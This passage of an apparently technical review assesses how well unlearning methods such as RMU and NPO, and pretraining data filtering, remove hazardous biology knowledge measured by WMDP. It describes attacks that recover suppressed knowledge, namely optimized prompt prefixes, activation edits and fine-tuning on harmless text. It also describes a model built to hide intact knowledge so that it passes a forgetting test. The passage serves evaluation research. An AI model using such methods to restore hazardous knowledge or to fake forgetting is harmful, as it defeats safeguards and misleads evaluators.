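Dang and colleagues' RMU model is a more direct counterexample, because its ordinary score was near chance. The prefix left its accuracy at 27.4%, but removing directions from its activations recovered 91% of the lost accuracy, and deleting weights recovered 71%. Neither change could have taught the model biology. Another tampering attack, training on Wikipedia articles, left their models well below the original accuracy, which is a further reason not to rely on any single attack.

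Fine-tuning the public Zephyr version of RMU on ten harmless texts, a test independent of both prefix searches, had already restored nearly all of its biology accuracy. The 36.4% score in 2026 therefore doesn't show that the same weights had lost the knowledge.

The evidence on the Llama version of RMU is less clear, because Diamant and colleagues report no attack that changes its weights or activations. The main reason for doubt is its 26% score on the harmless questions. It failed on these as completely as on the hazardous ones, so its low WMDP score doesn't show that the method found and removed the hazardous facts. The training either destroyed knowledge of biology in general or spread the noise to anything that resembles biology.

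Damage on this scale doesn't always stop the attack. The simNPO version of Llama-3-8B had a lower MMLU score than the RMU version and did about as badly on the harmless questions, but the prefix still recovered 79% of its lost biology accuracy. The damage may still protect an RMU model, because if harmless text also produces noise, enhanced GCG has no clean state to steer the model towards.

The way the group trained this model may be responsible. RMU's retain term, weighted by $\alpha$, is meant to keep the noise away from harmless text. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) applied RMU to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an $\alpha$ a thousand times the value Diamant and colleagues report, and the model kept its general ability. The comparison is uncertain because Diamant and colleagues call their $\alpha$ the "intervention strength", which may be a different quantity.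 In any case, RMU doesn't have to do this much damage to a Llama model. Prompt attacks had also recovered little from Che and colleagues' RMU version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but tampering restored 70% of the lost accuracy.

Two tests that need little compute would help show what happened to the 2026 Llama model. The first is to put the optimized prefix before the harmless questions. If accuracy stays at 26%, the prefix does not remove the noise at all, and its failure on the hazardous questions is not evidence about whether the model still has hazardous knowledge. The second is to fine-tune the model briefly on text unrelated to biology. If accuracy recovers on both the harmless and the hazardous questions, the edit had suppressed both kinds of knowledge together. If it recovers only on the harmless questions, that would be better evidence that the hazardous knowledge was removed than any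 score in the retest.

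## Comparison with models that never learned the material

A higher WMDP score under attack can come from the attack itself as well as from knowledge in the weights. A model trained without the forget set would help separate the two. It never learned the material, so any gain from the same attack must have another source.

Such a reference model would also show how low an unlearned model's score should be. Shankar and colleagues require a model to be equivalent to a retrained one before it counts as having truly forgotten. Researchers rarely train a model for this comparison, and a score near chance is only a rough substitute.

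### Leaving the papers out of pretraining

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained such models from scratch in *Deep Ignorance*. Each has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which is little by commercial standards, but a $476,000 compute contract covered the project's pretraining runs. They mainly wanted to protect models whose weights anyone can download, but they also offer their own models as a test bed for unlearning.

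To build the filter, they had another language model extract 6,178 technical terms from the papers in WMDP's biology forget set. Their strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase with more scientific text. The weak filter was the same in the main phase, but in the final phase a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored many of them, so only 4.96% were dropped.

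On a test set of labeled documents, the term list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Filtering therefore removed some ordinary biology too, which makes the filtered models an imperfect reference. Their general ability hardly suffered, with MMLU scores of 43.2% after strong filtering and 44.8% after weak filtering, compared with 44.9% for the unfiltered model.

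### Ignorance does not mean 25%

The table gives percent accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. For the last column, the prompt omitted the answer options, and the option text with the highest average log-probability per token counted as the model's answer.

| Model | All questions | Guessable questions | Other questions | Without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
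| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 | 24.4 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 | 26.8 |

The 405 "guessable" questions are the ones that three larger language models all answered correctly after seeing only the options. Across the whole benchmark, these models scored between 50% and 55% without seeing the questions. Some of that accuracy may come from knowledge of biology, which is sometimes enough to identify the one true statement among four. But much of it requires no biology, because always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the questions right.

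The filtered models scored about 40% when O'Brien and colleagues showed them the answer options, and close to chance when they didn't. The group then gave both filtered and unfiltered models extra training on almost 100,000 multiple-choice items, which had also been filtered. Both kinds of model gained about two points on the less guessable questions, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap between them.

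Most of the unlearning experiments treated 25% as the goal. If a model that never learned the material scores about 40%, an unlearned model at 25% or 30% scores lower than ignorance alone would explain. Noise or a tendency to choose one letter has probably also stopped it from using clues in the wording. An attack that only restored its ability to use those clues would raise its score by ten points or more without recovering any hazardous knowledge.

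A better recovery fraction would therefore start from the reference model's accuracy:

$$R_{\text{ref}} = \frac{A_{\text{attacked}} - A_{\text{reference}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{reference}}}.$$

Ideally, the researcher would measure all three accuracies under the same attack. Without a filtered version of Zephyr-7B, $A_{\text{reference}}$ for that model is a guess. The next table uses 40%, the filtered models' accuracy, and 50%, in case Zephyr-7B makes better use of clues. The other accuracies come from experiments by Łucki and colleagues, in which the original model scored 64.4%.

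| Attack | Accuracy (%) | Usual fraction | Reference at 40% | Reference at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix, RMU | 53.9 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Prefix, NPO | 46.0 | 0.47 | 0.25 | below 0 |
| Ten harmless texts, RMU | 61.6 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Ten harmless texts, NPO | 52.7 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

For RMU, fine-tuning recovers most of the knowledge when measured against either reference. The result for the prefix is less certain, and for NPO the recovered share could be anywhere from nothing to about half. Diamant and colleagues reached 36.4% with a prefix on the RMU model, which is below both references, so their attack may not have restored any hazardous knowledge.

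### Attacks on the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models in several ways and compared them with unfiltered models that had undergone circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting (RR). Tampering had undone RR in Che and colleagues' tests.

Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text shows the difference most clearly. It quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the scores of the filtered models, which had never learned the material. This supports researchers' inference that when fine-tuning on harmless text restores an unlearned model's hazardous knowledge, the model had never lost it.

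The group then fine-tuned on the forget set itself. Because this attack supplies the missing knowledge, it tests how much material a model needs to catch up, not whether any knowledge was hidden. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of computing. They expect an attacker would have more trouble obtaining good training data.

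They also ran two prompt attacks, one with 16 solved questions and one with a universal GCG string. On average, the filtered models resisted the GCG string better than the circuit-broken models did, and the solved questions less well. The scores appear only in a graph, but the group describes the filtered models as robust to both attacks, especially when the options were hidden.

The group also optimized a universal perturbation to the filtered models' activations on 32 questions and found it "surprisingly effective" at raising their multiple-choice scores. It did not work when the options were hidden, and the group suspects that it taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions. If so, removing directions from an RMU model's activations may also work partly through such tricks, although that attack only deletes information and so is less able to add them.

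The group also tried to strengthen the filter. They had a language model rewrite the forget-set papers to contain false information, then added these versions to the final phase of training, hoping that the false facts would displace the true ones. Instead, the filtered models' scores often rose. False biology can't teach correct answers, so the group suggests that the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit clues in the questions. An unlearned model that improves after training on harmless biology papers may also be exploiting such clues.

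The original form of Enhanced GCG would be hard to run on a filtered model, because two separately trained models usually arrange the same information differently and their activations can't be matched number by number. Researchers could instead optimize a prefix on an unlearned copy of the unfiltered model and then add it before the filtered model's questions. A large gain would mean that the prefix supplied answers or helped with the format. A failure to improve would be weaker evidence, because the prefix might carry information in a form that only the unlearned model can use.

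### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the forget set and had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit-broken models did badly even with the abstract, because their training disrupts how they process such text, wherever it comes from. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave protection whether or not the prompt included the abstract, but no model withstood an attacker who fine-tuned it and also supplied the abstract.

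Filtering hazardous material out of the training data gives little protection if the model can search the web, although a person with the same search tool could find the text without the model. A test of unlearning must use the same prompt on the unlearned model and on the reference model, which never learned the material, because a prompt that contains the answer will get it out of either.

The evidence from filtering is also limited. The group stopped training when the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP, and none of the models were trained to follow instructions. Larger models might infer more of the missing material from the data that remains. The group also cites other work in which filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models safer. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which occur in few documents, but not for general tendencies.

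### Distance from a retrained reference

A smaller experiment matches the unlearned model more closely to its reference. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught models of up to 1.7 billion parameters eight invented facts, four to be forgotten later and four to be kept. They trained the reference models the same way, but without the four facts to be forgotten. Nine models with five random seeds each gave them 45 pairs, and they tried several unlearning methods on every pair.

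They first measured the distance between an unlearned model and its reference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\Vert\, p_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the unlearned model assigns to continuation $y$ given prompt $x$, and $p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the reference model assigns to it. The divergence is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities.

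Gradient ascent and NPO ended at a distance of about 5 to 7 from a model that never saw the forgotten answers. They made those answers far less probable than they are in that model. The WMDP scores of 25% may be another case of this overshooting. Methods that steer the model back towards its state before it learned the facts came closer, at about 2 to 4.

However, this distance was measured only on the wordings used in training. When Yang and Yeung rephrased the prompts, models that had looked adequate still had much of the knowledge. On average, their loss on the facts they were trained to forget was 2.82 nats lower than on facts they had never learned, which corresponds to probabilities about 17 times as high. A model can therefore closely match its reference on familiar prompts and still encode the facts.

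#### A test on new wordings

Their next measure uses new wordings and doesn't need the reference. It needs only the base model, from before it learned the invented facts. For any fact $i$, they compute

$$\Delta_i = -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) + \log p_{\text{base}}(y_i \mid x_i),$$

which is the rise in the model's loss on the correct answer compared with the base model. They do this for the forgotten facts and for 16 other invented facts that no model ever saw. If the forgotten facts have clearly lower values than the unseen ones, the model still knows something about them.

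With only four unseen facts, the test could never reject a model, however much knowledge it retained. The test ranks all the values together, and the strongest possible result is that the four forgotten facts take the four lowest places. With four unseen facts, this happens by chance once in 70 arrangements, which is too often to count as significant when comparing 16 or 20 unlearned models at a time. With 16 unseen facts, the chance falls to one in 4,845, and the test rejected 498 of the 820 unlearned models.

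To validate the test, Yang and Yeung ran it on models that they knew either had or lacked the knowledge. It rejected the model that had learned the facts in all 45 cases and accepted the retrained reference in 44. It did less well on models built to hide knowledge. For one of these, they left the weights unchanged and subtracted a fixed amount from the output scores of the answers that were supposed to be forgotten. The test accepted this model in 28 of 45 cases, although its knowledge was fully intact. A stricter set of tests, which also required the answers to be about as improbable as in the reference, still accepted it in 12 cases.

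In those 12 cases, the fixed amount happened to make the answers about as improbable as they would be for a model that never learned the material. Someone who tuned the amount for each model could presumably pass more often. The group points out that retraining would expose the suppression, because the suppressed model relearns the facts immediately. They didn't test optimized prompts, so their results don't show whether models that pass the tests would withstand them.

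#### How close is close enough

Even a perfect unlearning method could not match the reference exactly, because training is partly random. When Yang and Yeung retrained the reference three times for each model family, its loss on 90% of individual facts differed between runs by at most 0.93 nats in the median family and 2.92 in the noisiest. A difference within this range between an unlearned model and the reference is not evidence of leftover knowledge.

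Their original fixed pass marks ignored this variation and were so strict that even the reference passed in only one of 45 cases. After they based the pass marks on the reference, 38 of the 820 unlearned models passed. Of these, 29 came from the noisiest family, where the tolerance was widest. When they applied the narrowest tolerance to every family, only four passed.

The test also fails when a model can infer the forgotten facts from what it keeps. TOFU's answers about invented authors follow a recognizable style, so the correct answers are still fairly probable under a model retrained without some of the authors, with a loss of 0.5 to 2 nats. The loss on entirely new questions is about 8 nats. A model passes the test only if forgotten facts look like new ones, and the test rejected all 16 unlearned models in each of three runs. Yang and Yeung prove, under fairly strong assumptions, that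 a rule based on such measurements can always pick a good model only if the measurements determine how improbable the answers would be under the reference model.

WMDP probably has the same problem, since much of hazardous biology can be inferred from biology that a model is supposed to keep. If so, its questions should not be compared with unrelated unseen facts. The right comparison would require a model that never learned the hazardous material, like those of O'Brien and colleagues.

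### Traces of knowledge in the activations

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, look for suppressed knowledge inside the model. They take a question about Harry Potter together with its answer, and make a copy in which invented names replace the real ones. Then they subtract the activations:

$$\Delta v_i = h(q_i) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h\left(a_i^{(k)}\right),$$

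where $h$ is the average activation vector of a text at one layer, $q_i$ is the original text and the $a_i^{(k)}$ are its $K$ renamed copies. The subtraction should cancel the grammar that the texts share and leave what the model associates with the real names.

If the model knows the subject, the group expects these differences to point in similar directions. If it doesn't, they should scatter. To measure the scatter, they divide the questions into $B$ groups, find the average direction $\hat{d}_b$ of each group and compute

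$$F = \frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{b \ne b'} \lVert \hat{d}_b - \hat{d}_{b'} \rVert_2^2.$$

Fragmentation, the paper's term for how scattered the groups' directions are, is 0 when all the groups point the same way and about 2 when their directions are unrelated. It can be computed without attacking the model or generating text.

The researchers validated the measure on ten models by comparing 96 questions about Harry Potter with 100 TOFU questions about fictional authors, whom the models can't have known. Fragmentation was higher for TOFU in every model, by 1.2 on average at the layer that best separated the two sets. The effect size depended heavily on the procedure. It was 18.9 standard deviations in the main comparison, 3.0 with a fixed layer, and only 0.7 in one of the checks on the number of batches.

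A more basic weakness of this comparison is that the Harry Potter questions repeat the same few names, and the procedure always replaces each with the same invented name, while TOFU's questions concern many different authors, each with a different replacement. The differences could therefore align across the Harry Potter questions and vary across TOFU's even if the model knew both subjects equally well. The group added Star Wars as another known subject, but this doesn't solve the problem. They could test for it with questions about many real authors, or about a single invented one.

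Peleg and colleagues explain that they varied the questions because training a model on data that leaves out the subject would cost too much. Such a model would let them keep the questions the same and vary only the knowledge.

### Where fragmentation and the attacks disagree

The group then unlearned Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare in three models with five methods, and compared the measures with the success of several attacks. Across 44 or 45 unlearned models, the rank correlation between fragmentation and GCG success was −0.06, so fragmentation did not predict how well this attack worked. GCG success correlated with two simpler measures of how similar the activations are (−0.51 and 0.45), but these leave out the group's main idea, the subtraction of renamed texts.

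A search of individual layers found a much stronger link, a correlation of −0.85 between GCG success and a related measure at layer 29. The correlation is based on 11 models and comes from one of 4,224 combinations of measure, layer and attack. It was narrowly significant after one correction for multiple testing and narrowly missed significance after another.

Fragmentation did correlate with success (−0.51) when the prompt contained five solved questions, but adding those questions recovered almost nothing. The unlearned models' scores changed by −3 to +2 questions out of 25.

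In some cases the fragmentation measure is hard to believe. After gradient ascent, Qwen2.5-7B's replies about Harry Potter no longer overlapped with the correct answers, yet its fragmentation fell from 0.53 to 0.28, which would mean the model knew the subject better than before. Gradient ascent may instead have pushed the activations for all kinds of text in one direction, which would also lower fragmentation.

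The GCG scores are no more reliable for comparison. They come from five questions per model, chosen because they have the shortest answers. For each question, the group optimized a suffix to elicit the beginning of the correct answer, and counted a success if the reply contained a keyword from that answer or overlapped with it enough. The attacker therefore already had the answer, and a success may only show that the suffix forced the model to write it.

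The scores for the unedited models are stranger still. All nine are zero, although these models had lost no knowledge and the suffixes aimed directly at the correct answers. The Harry Potter results for Llama-2-7B show how odd this is:

| Llama-2-7B | Overlap with correct answers | Fragmentation | GCG success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.131 | 0.507 | 0 of 5 |
| After RMU | 0.131 | 0.509 | 5 of 5 |

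RMU had hardly changed this model, which failed the group's own check for successful unlearning. It is hard to see why the same attack would always fail on one version and always work on the other. Peleg and colleagues don't explain the zeros, but they mention that the GCG software can corrupt the graphics processor's state on some machines, so some zeros may come from crashed runs. One caption also contradicts the full results. It gives Llama-3-8B a score of zero under every method, while the full results show complete success on it after RMU and NPO with a retain term.

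The group left the unedited models out of the correlations, but if other models scored zero for the same reason, those correlations are unreliable too. Almost all the models unlearned with gradient ascent also scored zero, and their replies had no overlap with the correct answers. The attack may have failed because these models could no longer write properly, or the attack may not have run.

The models that O'Brien and colleagues released would allow a cleaner test of fragmentation. A researcher could give the same biology questions to the unfiltered model, the filtered model and the circuit-broken version of the unfiltered model. If the measure detects suppressed knowledge, the circuit-broken model's fragmentation should be closer to the unfiltered model's than to the filtered model's. If it detects only disrupted processing, the circuit-broken model should have the highest fragmentation.
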